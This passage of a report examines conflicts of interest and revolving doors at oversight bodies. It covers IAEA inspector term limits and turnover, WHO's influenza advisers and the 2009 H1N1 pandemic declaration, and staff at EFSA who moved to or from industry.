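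The mistake distorts comparisons with later years. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) states that 360 of 1,136 regular professionals will leave within seven years. That is almost the same share as 307 of 950, but comparing it with 550 of 950 would suggest that turnover had collapsed. The 2021 report of the same title gives a lower figure for the years between.

| Forecast made in June | Regular professional staff | Expected to leave within seven years | Share | Reaching retirement age | Already on a final contract |
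|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 950 | 307 | 32% | not given | not given |
| 2021 | 1,215 | 317 | 26% | 283 | 34 |
| 2025 | 1,136 | 360 | 32% | 277 | 83 |

These forecasts are a poor guide to how many people the limit will remove. The two recent ones count only staff who are retiring or already hold a final contract. They leave out, for example, a professional who joined in 2024 on a first three-year contract, whom the limit would normally require to leave by 2031. Actual departures have been much higher, with 249 people leaving in the two years to June 2025. At that rate, about 870 would leave in seven years, including some whom the agency has not yet hired.

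The IAEA does not explain why the number of staff on final contracts more than doubled after 2021. It reports that 199 professional posts were vacant in June 2025, up from 144 two years earlier, because budget constraints had delayed some hiring. When the limit forces someone to leave and their post stays empty, the agency loses their experience without gaining the new knowledge that is supposed to justify the limit.

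### What it costs

Poor handovers cause some of the damage. Zhang and Inomata heard of key staff who had left without passing on essential information, which in some cases seriously disrupted their divisions' work and hurt the agency's reputation with its partners. The reviewers also listed the expense of recruiting and training replacements, hardship for people who cannot find another job, and weaker loyalty and morale. Good candidates may not apply if the job offers no security.

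Most of the staff who answered the reviewers' survey opposed the policy or wanted to reform it, but only 37 per cent responded. Most of the agency officials and member-state representatives the reviewers interviewed wanted to keep it. Both sides had a stake in the policy, since it puts staff at risk of unemployment and returns trained people to member states.

The agency's secretariat calculated that the policy saves money. It compared hiring two people in succession, for seven years each, with hiring one person for fourteen. The second hire adds EUR 74,000 in costs but saves EUR 150,000, leaving a net saving of EUR 76,000, or about EUR 5,400 a year. Much of the saving probably comes from pay, which tends to rise with length of service.

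IRENA came to the opposite conclusion about its own professionals. In a 2021 paper, it estimated that keeping them longer would save $4.2 million over ten years, about 2 per cent of their projected cost. It also estimated that keeping support staff until retirement would cost $2.3 million more than replacing them. IRENA's management was arguing for longer service and most IAEA officials favoured rotation, so each calculation for professional staff suited the organisation that made it. The sums are also too small to settle the matter, and neither calculation covered the effect on the quality of inspections, which matters far more.

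### Stricter limits at other organisations

Zhang and Inomata wrote that, unlike the IAEA, three organisations made no exceptions for staff subject to the limit. These were the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies that countries destroy their chemical weapons, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which monitors the world for nuclear explosions, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The rules that IRENA collected nine years later show that the OPCW and the CTBTO did make exceptions.

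| Organisation | Normal limit for professional staff | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Five years, extendable to seven | Long-term appointments, renewable until retirement |
| OPCW | Seven years | Linguists; longer service for some staff until April 2016; rehired inspectors |
| CTBTO | Seven years | Staff with essential expertise or memory, after a panel has compared them with other candidates |
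| IRENA | Seven years | Up to two more years, plus up to four for staff in post in January 2017 |
| OSCE | Ten years | None beyond ten years |

The OPCW's history is the best evidence of how a strict limit affects an inspectorate. In 2003 its member states decided that one-seventh of the staff subject to the limit should turn over each year, the rate a seven-year limit implies. In the same decision, they let the Director-General keep some people longer to protect the organisation's finances and ability to do its work. In 2011 they narrowed this exception to the work of verifying and inspecting weapons destruction, capped total service at ten years and set the exception to expire in April 2016.

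Before that date, the member states created another exception. In December 2014 they allowed the Director-General to rehire former inspectors, citing the need to retain expertise specific to chemical weapons. The organisation could rehire a former inspector only if it had no other qualified candidate with relevant experience and the inspector had been away for a full year, and for no more than three years. Rehired inspectors could make up no more than 20 per cent of the total.

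Governments that had chosen a strict limit repeatedly needed people it would have removed. This is good evidence that the expertise was hard to replace, although it does not show that any inspection suffered. Rehiring may also create a new conflict of interest, because a former inspector might spend the year away working for a government or company and then return to inspect it.

IRENA advises countries on renewable energy and does not inspect them, so it has less reason to worry about capture. Its management argued that turnover was costly, caused a loss of knowledge and made it harder to compete for good staff. Management warned that under the existing rules IRENA would have to replace its entire staff of 151 within ten years, and proposed open-ended contracts for selected professionals after five years of satisfactory service. The paper's warning that "all institutional memory will be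 lost" goes too far, because people who leave at different times can train their successors. But if an organisation hired most of its staff at about the same time, many of them would reach the limit together.

### Where returning Americans went

Little information exists about what IAEA staff do after they leave. The most detailed account is *Safeguards Workforce Repatriation, Retention and Utilization* (Gallucci and Poe, 2015), a Brookhaven National Laboratory study for the part of the US Energy Department that works on safeguards. Gallucci and Poe interviewed 11 returning Americans by telephone, then sent an online questionnaire to 35, of whom 20 replied. Only eight of the 20 had been salaried IAEA employees. The others were junior professional officers or "cost-free experts", whose governments pay for their time at the agency.

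Several respondents mentioned in their comments where they were working, although the questionnaire did not ask. Their employers included the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories, the Energy Department and a congressional committee. One had gone back to managing software products, and a few were working for the IAEA again. Gallucci and Poe concluded that national laboratories actively recruited people returning from the agency and that few of those returning had major difficulty finding a job related to safeguards.

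Once hired, many had little chance to use what they had learned. Eighteen of the 20 thought they had come home with valuable skills. Asked whether their employer recognised and made good use of their safeguards expertise, 11 ticked yes and 12 ticked no, so some ticked both. Nine spent less than a day a week on safeguards, including five who spent no time on it at all, and 13 of the 20 wanted to do more. The most common explanation was lack of funding. One former inspector sensed a stereotype that inspectors "just fill out forms". Another respondent had spent two years applying to laboratories, federal agencies and think tanks without finding a safeguards job, while the United States was preparing to verify the nuclear deal with Iran.

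These answers cast some doubt on the claim that member states benefit when their nationals return, but the sample is too small to prove much. With 20 replies, a result of 55 per cent could easily be 20 points too high or too low, even with a random sample. The researchers did not pick people at random, and most of the telephone interviewees came from Brookhaven's own records, which probably favoured people who had kept in touch with the laboratories. All had returned to a country with an unusually large network of nuclear laboratories, so their experience may not be a good guide to what happens elsewhere.

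One respondent worked in the IAEA's safeguards department for five years, returned to Livermore to manage work on the safety and control of nuclear weapons, and had just begun a second assignment with the same IAEA team. The survey contains no evidence that such moves affected anyone's judgement, but it included no questions about how people had behaved at the agency.

### When the next employer is a government

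A limit on service gives the staff it covers a reason to think about their next employer, and safeguards specialists have few to choose from. In the United States, the most likely employers have close ties to the agency's work. GAO calculated that in 2022 the US government paid $105 million of the agency's $418 million regular budget and gave its safeguards programme another $31 million in cash and help, such as technical experts. It also spent more than $103 million on domestic activities that indirectly supported safeguards, including research at national laboratories.

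Several of these laboratories helped develop a station that can identify and measure cylinders of uranium without an inspector present. The agency was testing it in 2022. Another laboratory helped develop software for planning safeguards work in each country. An American inspector could therefore leave the agency to work for a laboratory that develops equipment for it and is owned by a government with a strong interest in what inspectors find in Iran.

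An inspector from a country whose facilities are under close scrutiny might face the opposite pressure, because finding no problems there could win favour at home. However, none of these sources documents an inspector who changed a finding to please a future employer.

The Brookhaven comments count slightly against the idea that future jobs sway inspectors. A job can sway inspectors only if their decisions affect their chance of getting it, and the Americans' prospects seemed to depend mostly on research budgets. Some employers treated the Americans' time in Vienna as a curiosity. But a government that rewarded helpful inspectors would be unlikely to tell them so openly, and a survey about job satisfaction would not reveal the practice.

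According to GAO, inspectors' salaries come only from the agency's regular budget. Every member state contributes to that budget, so no single donor pays for an inspector. The agency adopted this rule because voluntary contributions are unreliable, but it also gives inspectors' independence some protection. The rule does not cover everyone who works at the agency. Between 2023 and 2025, member states paid for 57 junior professional officers there, and the Brookhaven respondents included junior officers and cost-free experts who had worked in the safeguards department.

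Long-term appointments may protect independence better than the limit does, because an inspector who can stay until retirement has no need to impress a government or laboratory as a future employer. Long-serving inspectors may become too familiar with the people they inspect, but moving them between divisions can reduce that risk. A strict term limit, whether for nuclear or AI inspectors, also prevents some of this familiarity, but it forces every inspector to look for work elsewhere.

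### Rules on work after leaving

An organisation's rules about staff members' next jobs become more important when it makes them leave. In 2017 Sukayri found that contracts across the UN system did not mention staff members' conflict-of-interest obligations after they left. The existing restrictions mostly concerned purchasing. For example, former UN staff who had taken part in purchasing could not work for a UN supplier for one year or lobby the organisation for two years.

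The IAEA's two-year ban on suppliers hiring its former staff also served to prevent unfair advantages in bidding for contracts. As Sukayri describes it, the ban would not stop an inspector from joining a government whose facilities they had inspected, or a company that runs a nuclear plant but sells nothing to the agency.

Sukayri recommended that by December 2019 UN organisations write restrictions on later work into their contracts. He thought a signed clause would give them some of the leverage they lacked over former employees. The OECD was working on a confidentiality rule that would extend disciplinary measures to former staff.

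The IAEA says it revised consultants' contracts between 2019 and 2021 to strengthen the provisions on conflicts of interest, including possible commercial advantage. Its 2025 staffing report mentions the consultants' terms again but no new obligations for regular staff who leave. Such obligations would not necessarily appear in a staffing report, so Sukayri's finding, which describes the position in 2017, may no longer hold.

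An ordinary cooling-off period would fit badly with the rotation policy. If former inspectors could not work for national nuclear bodies for two years, member states would have to wait for the expertise the policy is meant to give them, and specialists could be left without an income just after the agency had ended their contracts. A narrower restriction might work better, such as letting former inspectors join a national regulator but keeping them out of its dealings with the IAEA over plants they had inspected. The agency would still have to trust member states to enforce the restriction on their own employees.

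## The World Health Organization's influenza advisers in 2009

On 11 June 2009 Margaret Chan, director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared an influenza pandemic. The virus, a new H1N1 strain known as swine flu, was milder than many experts had feared, and several European governments were left with large stocks of unneeded vaccine. A year later, journalists reported that some of WHO's influenza advisers had worked for companies that made vaccines and antiviral drugs.

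Most of these advisers were academics or government scientists who advised WHO part-time, and some also consulted for manufacturers. They had not gone through a revolving door in the way a departing IAEA inspector might.

Accounts of the affair often treat two groups of advisers as one. One group wrote parts of WHO's 2004 guidance on drugs and vaccines, and the other sat on the Emergency Committee that advised Chan in 2009. Only one person is known to have belonged to both.

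### The 2004 guidance and its authors

In October 2002 WHO brought influenza experts to Geneva to discuss how countries should use vaccines and antiviral drugs in a pandemic. Representatives of Roche, which makes the antiviral oseltamivir (Tamiflu), and of the vaccine maker Aventis Pasteur also attended. The guidelines that WHO published in 2004 included annexes by three professors. *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), a joint investigation by the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found that all three had received money from manufacturers.

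| Author and subject | Who paid, for what and when | Declared to WHO? | Declared to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred Hayden, antiviral drugs | Roche, for lectures and consultancy while he worked on the guidance; GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), for the same, until 2002 | He says experts filled out forms for the 2002 meeting | In other publications, but not in the guidance |
| Arnold Monto, vaccines | Roche and GSK, for consultancy and research, and ViroPharma, for research, between 2000 and 2004 | He says WHO requests forms before any meeting | In journals, but not in the guidance |
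| Karl Nicholson, pandemic influenza | Roche and GSK, for travel, speaking and consultancy; Wyeth, Chiron and Berna Biotech, for consultancy; all before he wrote the annex | He says WHO requires forms from people attending meetings | In the BMJ and The Lancet in 2003, but not in the guidance |

Cohen and Carter did not report how much the companies paid. Nicholson told them his financial relations with Roche had ended in 2001. They asked WHO for the declaration forms, but Chan's office refused, so outsiders could not check what the three men had disclosed.

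WHO clearly failed to inform its readers of its advisers' industry ties. Steven Miles, a bioethicist quoted in CIDRAP News' *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* (2010), pointed out that health officials in countries such as Thailand or Nepal might have no access to the journals in which the experts had declared their interests. A week after the BMJ article appeared, WHO expressed regret for not listing the advisers' industry connections, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO defends pandemic actions, says rules need tightening*.

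WHO had adopted rules on conflicts of interest in 2003. As Cohen and Carter describe them, people with a conflict were to stay out of the work it affected. But the director-general's office decided whether to release declarations of interest, and could do so only if someone questioned a meeting's objectivity. WHO would not explain how it had applied the rules to the three authors.

Hayden advised that countries considering antivirals would need to stockpile them in advance because supplies were very limited. This suited Roche, and many countries followed the advice. The evidence for oseltamivir was weaker than these purchases might suggest. Hayden had been a main author of a Roche-sponsored study that claimed the drug cut hospital admissions by 60 per cent. Reviewers from the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that assesses medical evidence, later could not verify this claim. Pekka Kurki,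 who helped assess the drug for the European Medicines Agency, told Cohen and Carter that its effects in trials were clear but "not very impressive", and that the trials had not shown an effect on serious complications.

However, fear of a pandemic could have produced the same advice without any payments. In 1999 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a rival drug, GSK's zanamivir, after its advisers had voted 13 to 4 against it. Michael Elashoff, the agency statistician who reviewed the drug, said managers wanted something on the market in case of a pandemic.

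Michael Osterholm, an infectious-disease specialist at the University of Minnesota, also defended the guidance. He said it was naive to think that three of the 22 scientists and officials who contributed had controlled the result. His argument is stronger for the guidelines as a whole than for an annex with one author. Still, nobody has produced an earlier draft or other document showing that a payment changed the advice.

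Companies also had indirect ties to WHO. WHO prepared its 1999 pandemic plan with the European Scientific Working Group on Influenza, which Cohen and Carter found was funded entirely by Roche and other manufacturers. The plan named the group but did not mention its funding. Daniel Lavanchy, a WHO employee who helped write the plan, had appeared at a Roche-sponsored symposium the year before. Albert Osterhaus, the group's chair, said in 2010 that it kept a "clear firewall" between its work and its funders and listed the funders on its website.

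### The Emergency Committee

The Emergency Committee was a separate body with a narrower job. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds 194 countries, the director-general must consult such a committee before deciding whether an outbreak is an international emergency, but the committee can only advise. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011) contains the most detailed account of the Emergency Committee's work, written by a review committee under Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine.

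Chan first convened the committee on 25 April 2009, and it advised her that the outbreak was an emergency. On the alert scale WHO used then, Phase 6 meant a pandemic. When Chan moved from Phase 4 to Phase 5 at the end of April, she consulted only the committee's chair, vice-chair and rapporteur. The full committee met four times before she declared Phase 6 on 11 June.

According to WHO's *Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 briefing note 19* (2009), all the members signed a confidentiality agreement, declared their interests and worked without pay. WHO named only the chair, John Mackenzie, an Australian professor of infectious diseases, and said secrecy would protect the others from outside pressure. It published their names on 10 August 2010, when Chan declared the emergency over. There were 15 members and one adviser, so many reports refer to 16 members.

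Six of the 16 had declared interests. The table follows WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*, which gives few dates or amounts.

| Person | Declared interest | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|
| Nancy Cox | Support from an international drug-industry federation for influenza vaccine research and virus work | Her unit at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |
| Arnold Monto | Current and past consultancies for GSK, Novartis, Roche, Baxter and Sanofi, each worth less than $10,000; a Sanofi Pasteur grant for a 2007–08 vaccine trial | Monto for the consultancies; his university research unit for the grant |
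| John Wood | Contract research for Sanofi Pasteur, CSL, Novartis, PowderMed and the industry federation | His unit at a British government-backed standards institute |
| Maria Zambon | Contract work for vaccine makers including Sanofi, Novartis, CSL, Baxter and GSK | The UK Health Protection Agency centre where she worked |
| Neil Ferguson (adviser) | Consultancies for Roche, Novartis and GSK that ended in 2007, worth less than $7,000 in total that year | Ferguson |
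| Claude Thibeault | Medical consultant to the International Air Transport Association since 2004 | Not stated |

All six had declared these interests to WHO, which shared them with the rest of the committee. WHO did not publish them until August 2010, though some were already known. Cohen and Carter had reported in June, from GSK's published figures, that the company paid Monto $3,000 in speaker's fees during 2009.

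Sukkar (2010), in *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma*, reported that five of the 16, four members and Ferguson, had past or present ties to the drug industry. A fifth member, Thibeault, declared an interest in aviation. His tie was arguably more relevant to the committee's work than the drug-company ties were, because the committee gave advice on travel. On 27 April Chan recommended that countries keep their borders open and not restrict international travel. This does not show that Thibeault swayed the advice, and WHO had deliberately sought members who knew about aviation.

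Monto was also the only one of the three authors from 2004 on this list, and the only person on it with current consultancies for drug companies. Manufacturers' payments connected with Cox, Wood and Zambon went to their institutions, and the Health Protection Agency said Wood and Zambon had gained nothing personally. A laboratory can come to depend on contract income, but so can the public programmes it supports, and standards laboratories have to work with manufacturers to test vaccines.

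WHO decided that none of these interests justified excluding anyone, even from part of a meeting. Ferguson told Sukkar that the committee had advised on the features of the disease and the stage of the pandemic but never on drugs or vaccines. WHO took its vaccine advice from another group, the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization, whose members it named publicly.

### Did commercial interests produce the declaration?

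Even if the committee never discussed vaccines, its advice could affect their sales. Several European governments had signed "sleeping contracts" with manufacturers after the bird flu scare of the mid-2000s, and these would take effect when WHO declared a pandemic. JP Morgan estimated that manufacturers would make $7 billion to $10 billion from H1N1 vaccines in 2009.

In December 2009 Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and outgoing member of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, tabled a motion entitled "Faked pandemics – A threat for health". The assembly, which is made up of national politicians from across Europe and is separate from the European Union, asked Paul Flynn, a British MP, to investigate. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, Flynn (2010) criticised WHO for secrecy and governments for wasting money. France had ordered 94 million doses and cancelled 50 million, but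 only 5.7 million people there had received the vaccine by March 2010. France's final bill for vaccines was €365 million.

Flynn raised the possibility that the industry had influenced WHO but did not establish it. He wrote on his blog that he and the BMJ's editor had "just avoided saying it was the Pharmas that did it". Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO flu misconduct debate polarising as independent review advances* (2010) reported that the assembly adopted his resolution calling for more openness by 60 votes to one, with one abstention. The vote shows that these politicians had little confidence in WHO's procedures, but it is not evidence of why Chan acted.

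The most concrete part of the charge was Cohen and Carter's claim that the declaration had triggered the contracts. Butler replied in *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*, a Nature article, that Britain, France, Canada, Switzerland and other countries had placed large orders weeks before it. On 22 May the United States had ordered $649 million worth of the vaccine's active ingredient and $283 million worth of adjuvant, which strengthens the body's response to a vaccine. When Butler put these dates to Cohen and Carter, they conceded he was right.

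The June declaration cannot have caused orders that governments placed in May. But Butler's claim that the committee could not have influenced those orders "in any way" is too strong. The committee had already advised Chan that the outbreak was an international emergency, and governments might have bought vaccine partly for that reason. WHO's review committee accepted that Phase 6 would trigger some advance-purchase agreements. Manufacturers therefore had something to gain from the declaration, although less than the original accusation implied.

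Critics also accused WHO of changing the definition of a pandemic so that it could declare one. Until 4 May 2009 a WHO web page described influenza pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The new text said they could be mild or severe. Wodarg argued that Chan could not have declared a pandemic without a lower threshold.

WHO replied that its formal definition had always depended on how far a disease spread. Fineberg's committee agreed, and found that web staff had been removing language written with the much deadlier H5N1 bird flu in mind. WHO had also revised its guidance on the alert phases, but said it had finalised those changes in February 2009, before anyone had identified the new virus. If so, it cannot have written the guidance to fit this outbreak. The web page did change during the outbreak, without notice to readers, but it did not set the rules for declaring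 Phase 6.

It still mattered that WHO defined a pandemic without regard to severity, because a severity test might have delayed or prevented the declaration. Flynn reported that China, Britain, Japan and about a dozen other countries had urged WHO to be cautious because an early announcement could cause panic. WHO may have chosen a poor trigger for expensive national plans, but that would not prove that manufacturers influenced the choice.

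The timing of Chan's decision is better evidence against the charge. If she had wanted to help manufacturers, she would have had reason to declare a pandemic early. Mackenzie told Fineberg's committee that at the World Health Assembly in May several countries had made "quite an impassioned plea" for her to wait for good evidence of sustained spread elsewhere. She waited until the virus was undeniably spreading within communities in several regions. The documented outside pressure on WHO therefore came from governments and favoured delay.

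Early medical reports also gave officials reason to worry. Of 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41 per cent of those died. The disease disproportionately affected young people. Most cases proved to be mild, but governments had to order vaccine before they could know this. Flynn's criticism is stronger for the months that followed, when WHO kept its highest alert in place despite growing evidence that the pandemic was moderate.

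Chan denied the accusation. "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making", she wrote, as quoted in Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO's Chan responds to allegations of misconduct on flu pandemic* (2010). Her denial is weaker evidence than the dates, since she would presumably have said the same if the charge were true.

### The Fineberg review

Fineberg's committee reported in May 2011 that it had found no evidence of misconduct and no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's advice or decisions. It had interviewed staff, advisers and industry representatives, and WHO had given it unrestricted access to internal documents.

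The review committee also emailed the Emergency Committee's 15 members, and eight of them replied, as did one adviser. None said they had noticed pressure from third parties. Some thought Phase 6 had come too late, and nobody thought it had come too early. The seven who did not reply might have answered differently, and a member who had favoured a manufacturer would be unlikely to admit it. The documents and the delay support the review committee's conclusion better than these replies do.

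The review had some ties to the people it examined. Chan had proposed it. Cohen and Carter found that 13 of its original 29 members were on the roster of experts from which WHO chooses emergency committees. Mackenzie was also one of the 29, but he later resigned and gave evidence to the review instead. Fineberg, however, had been sceptical of influenza experts in the past. In a 1978 study of an earlier American swine flu scare, he had warned that expert panels tend towards "group think" and overselling.

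Group thinking of that kind, which resembles the shared outlook Kwak described in banking regulation, is harder to rule out than bribery. Influenza specialists, whether or not a company paid them, had spent a decade preparing for a terrible pandemic and may have been too ready to see one. Fineberg's committee acknowledged that planning for H5N1 had shaped the response, but attributed WHO's caution to the ordinary public-health instinct to prevent deaths. Both explanations fit WHO's decisions even if no drug company paid anyone.

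The committee was much more critical of how WHO handled conflicts of interest. It found that WHO lacked sufficiently robust, systematic and open procedures for disclosing and managing them, and had not dealt with the Emergency Committee's potential conflicts in good time.

### What secrecy cost

Mackenzie argued for anonymity because he had seen drug companies, makers of diagnostic tests and governments put pressure on experts during the 2003 SARS outbreak. He thought the pressure would be "enormous" if the committee's members were known. Five of the nine people who answered the review's email wanted the names disclosed, and four, including Mackenzie, wanted them kept secret.

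People who did not know who sat on the Emergency Committee blamed the wrong experts. David Salisbury chaired the immunisation advisory group, whose membership was public. He told Cohen and Carter that journalists had subjected its members to "unfair personal abuse" over changes to the alert phases and the definition of a pandemic, on which the group had given no advice. Scientists whom reporters suspected of sitting on the Emergency Committee could not confirm it because of their confidentiality agreements.

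Secrecy also made WHO's defence less credible. Ten of the committee's 15 members had declared no relevant interest, but WHO could not show this while it withheld the list of members, and critics could imagine a committee full of paid consultants. Media criticism began in July 2009, but WHO did not respond to the allegations until 3 December. Fineberg's committee concluded that WHO should have named the members from the start, and that its reluctance to admit mistakes had made it harder to refute false accusations.

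A health agency can lose public trust without making a biased decision, and people who doubt its motives may ignore its next warning. By December 2009, only about 10 per cent of people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Ireland had received the vaccine. Flynn attributed weak demand to doubts about the vaccines' safety and effectiveness, so the dispute over WHO's advisers was at most a partial cause.

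### The rules since

Fineberg's committee recommended that WHO name proposed members of an emergency committee, along with their relevant relationships, and let the public comment during a probationary period. It also wanted clear standards for disqualifying people, a procedure for exceptions and a designated ethics officer. The emergency committee's discussions could stay confidential. In 2011 the World Health Assembly urged member states to support all 15 of the review's recommendations, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*.

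WHO has since become more open. It has named members of later emergency committees, including those who advised on Covid-19, while they were still serving. Its 2014 guidelines on experts' declarations of interests explain how staff should assess an interest and when they should limit an expert's role.

Amendments to the International Health Regulations, which took effect for most countries in September 2025, require the director-general to tell governments both who sits on an emergency committee and what it advised. They also create a category called a "pandemic emergency", which depends on actual or likely strain on health systems and disruption to society or the economy, as well as on spread. A virus that spread worldwide but caused little harm would not qualify, which addresses much of the 2009 dispute over definitions.

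WHO still relies on advisers to declare their interests honestly, so its lists can easily be incomplete. In 2010 its spokesman, Gregory Hartl, described the declarations as "an honour-based system". The version of Ferguson's entry that Sukkar reproduced the day after publication omitted Novartis, which WHO's current page includes. The omission was minor, but WHO learned of it only from Ferguson, and says it revised his entry after he sent more information.

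It is also unclear how far WHO should go beyond disclosure. Nicholson warned that excluding everyone with a conflict could deprive WHO of important new information, much of which companies hold. Ferguson thought it would be hard to find a true expert on influenza drugs or vaccines who had never worked with a manufacturer, but he thought scientists with a current financial tie to a product's maker should probably stay out of policy discussions about that product. Barbara Mintzes, a drug-policy researcher at the University of British Columbia, suggested letting such experts give evidence without sitting on the committee that decides. Under her proposal, WHO could still have drawn on Hayden's knowledge of antivirals in 2002, but someone else would have written the advice.

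### Staff who left for vaccine makers

A move by a WHO influenza official to a manufacturer would be a revolving door in the strict sense. The best-known case is Klaus Stöhr, who led WHO's pandemic preparedness until 2007 and then joined Novartis, which sold H1N1 vaccine in 2009. He left two years before the pandemic declaration, so any favour to his future employer would have to appear in WHO's earlier planning. Neither Flynn nor Cohen and Carter presented evidence of such a favour.

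Stöhr's later comments did not help vaccine makers either. Flynn quoted him as saying that moving to Phase 6 so early was unnecessary in hindsight, and that WHO had missed signs from the southern hemisphere during the summer of 2009.

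## The European Food Safety Authority: departures to industry and disputes over its experts

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) publishes its experts' declarations of interests, whereas outsiders could not see those of WHO's influenza advisers in 2009. Campaigners have used EFSA's declarations to count the experts with ties to industry, and they have argued with EFSA since 2011 about which ties should count. Several of EFSA's staff and board members have also moved to or from the food industry.

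### Who does what at the authority

EFSA is based in Parma, Italy, and advises the EU on the safety of products such as food additives, pesticides and genetically modified crops. The European Commission and member states then decide what companies may sell.

EFSA's scientific opinions come from ten panels of outside scientists, about 210 people in all, who serve three-year terms and keep their jobs at universities, research institutes or national agencies. Hundreds more sit on temporary working groups that draft opinions for the panels. Staff in Parma, most of them on renewable five-year contracts, organise the work. A management board appoints the outside experts and adopts the policy on their independence.

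In *Recruitment Errors* (2017), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, estimated that assessing companies' products made up about two-thirds of EFSA's workload. The panels judge these products from studies that the manufacturer carried out or paid for, and do no experiments themselves, so even a panel with no ties to industry would depend on industry's data. Companies used to keep parts of these studies secret, until a 2019 law provided for their systematic release from 2021.

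### A unit head who joined Syngenta

Suzy Renckens ran EFSA's staff unit on genetically modified organisms for five years, until her contract ended on 31 March 2008. On 15 May she joined Syngenta, a company that produces and sells genetically modified plants, as its head of biotechnology regulatory affairs for Europe, Africa and the Middle East. Corporate Europe Observatory's *European Ombudsman demands EFSA admits failure over revolving door* (2011) named her and Syngenta.

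EU staff rules require anyone who plans to take a job within two years of leaving an EU institution to notify that institution. If the job relates to work the person did in their last three years there and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. It has 30 working days to decide, and if it does not reply in that time, the job is considered approved.

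Renckens announced her move four days after starting her new job, in an email telling former colleagues and panel members that she would be "among those asking about progress on specific files". The rules called for a form listing her old tasks, her new ones and any links between them. EFSA has no record of acting on the move until Testbiotech, a German non-profit group, asked about it in November 2009. The next month EFSA wrote to ask Renckens where she was working, although she had already met its staff several times as a representative of Syngenta.

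Testbiotech complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. EFSA told him it had considered the move and found no conflict of interest, because Renckens had only managed a secretariat and only the panel could adopt opinions. It could not produce any record of this assessment. In draft recommendations in December 2011, the Ombudsman asked EFSA to admit that it had broken its own procedures and had not looked into the matter thoroughly enough. EFSA never fully did so, and he closed the case in May 2013 with a finding of maladministration.

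The Ombudsman accepted that EFSA might have been right to see no conflict, but objected that it had asked only whether Renckens could take part in decisions. He said it should have compared her old and new tasks and considered what she had learned about how the panels worked in five years in charge of the unit. He stressed that he was judging EFSA's conduct and not hers, and EFSA said it knew of no evidence that she had disclosed confidential information.

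Testbiotech argued that a head of unit could influence the panel by preparing its decisions and drafting its guidelines. That is plausible, but the complaint did not identify an opinion that Renckens had softened. The better-supported concern is that Syngenta could use her contacts and her knowledge of the process after she left EFSA. A restriction on contact would have dealt with much of this without keeping her out of work. When another employee left for industry in 2011, EFSA barred him for a year from approaching former colleagues and experts for non-public information. EU rules now also ban senior officials from lobbying for one year after they leave.

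Nobody established when Renckens and Syngenta first discussed the job. The Ombudsman therefore wanted serving staff to disclose such negotiations, and EFSA changed its rules in 2012 to require this. But EFSA would treat negotiations as a conflict of interest only if the employee had received an offer and had tasks that affected its decisions. The Ombudsman thought this too narrow. The new rule might not have applied to Renckens, given how EFSA described the work of a head of unit.

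### The board's chair and recruits from industry

Diána Bánáti chaired EFSA's management board. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Conflicts of interest scandals at EFSA* (2017), José Bové, a member of the European Parliament, drew attention in September 2010 to her position at the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI). Food, chemical, pesticide and drug companies finance ILSI, and its founders include Coca-Cola, Heinz and Kraft. Bánáti said she would give up the position. In May 2012 she resigned from EFSA to become ILSI's executive director.

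The board chooses EFSA's panel members and sets the rules on their interests, but it does not approve scientific opinions, so Bánáti had less chance than a panel member to favour a particular product. She was chair when EFSA adopted a new independence policy in December 2011. ILSI had a stake in that policy because many EFSA experts took part in ILSI activities. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced her. Her move reduced ILSI's access to EFSA, because EFSA then told its experts to give up their ILSI positions if they wanted to keep working with the agency.

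EFSA also recruited from industry, hiring Barbara Gallani as communications director in May 2016. She had spent more than eight years at the Food and Drink Federation, which lobbies for British food manufacturers, and Corporate Europe Observatory objected that she had no cooling-off period. A communications director does not assess products, but she can affect how the public hears about the results of those assessments.

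The year before, H. Verhagen had become head of EFSA's department for risk assessment and scientific assistance, a more scientific post. He had sat on the nutrition panel since 2006 and on an ILSI committee until 2009, and had worked for Unilever and then for the Dutch public health institute. EFSA checks applicants' interests before it offers them a job, but the cooling-off periods it later introduced for outside experts do not cover its staff.

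### Parliament's sanction and the auditors' review

Each year the European Parliament decides whether to approve EFSA's spending. In May 2012 it postponed approval of the 2010 accounts for six months. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes this to anger over Bánáti's new job, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the Parliament also postponed approval of the European Medicines Agency's accounts, partly over its handling of conflicts of interest. EFSA had already spent the money, so the delay probably harmed its reputation more than its work.

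In 2011 the Parliament asked the European Court of Auditors to examine how EU agencies dealt with conflicts of interest. The court's report, *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (2012), covered the agencies for food, medicines, chemicals and aviation safety, and found that none managed conflicts adequately. EFSA and the medicines agency had the most advanced rules, while the aviation agency had no policy of its own.

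EFSA handled declarations of interest much better than the chemicals agency, which collected them from its staff but kept them unopened in sealed envelopes. When the auditors opened some, they found that one senior official was renting a flat to a company with many applications before the chemicals agency. EFSA screened experts before appointing them, tracked their declarations with special software and asked about their interests again at each meeting. However, it had no clear criteria for deciding which interests should rule someone out, and like the other agencies it did not always check declarations against information it already had, such as CVs.

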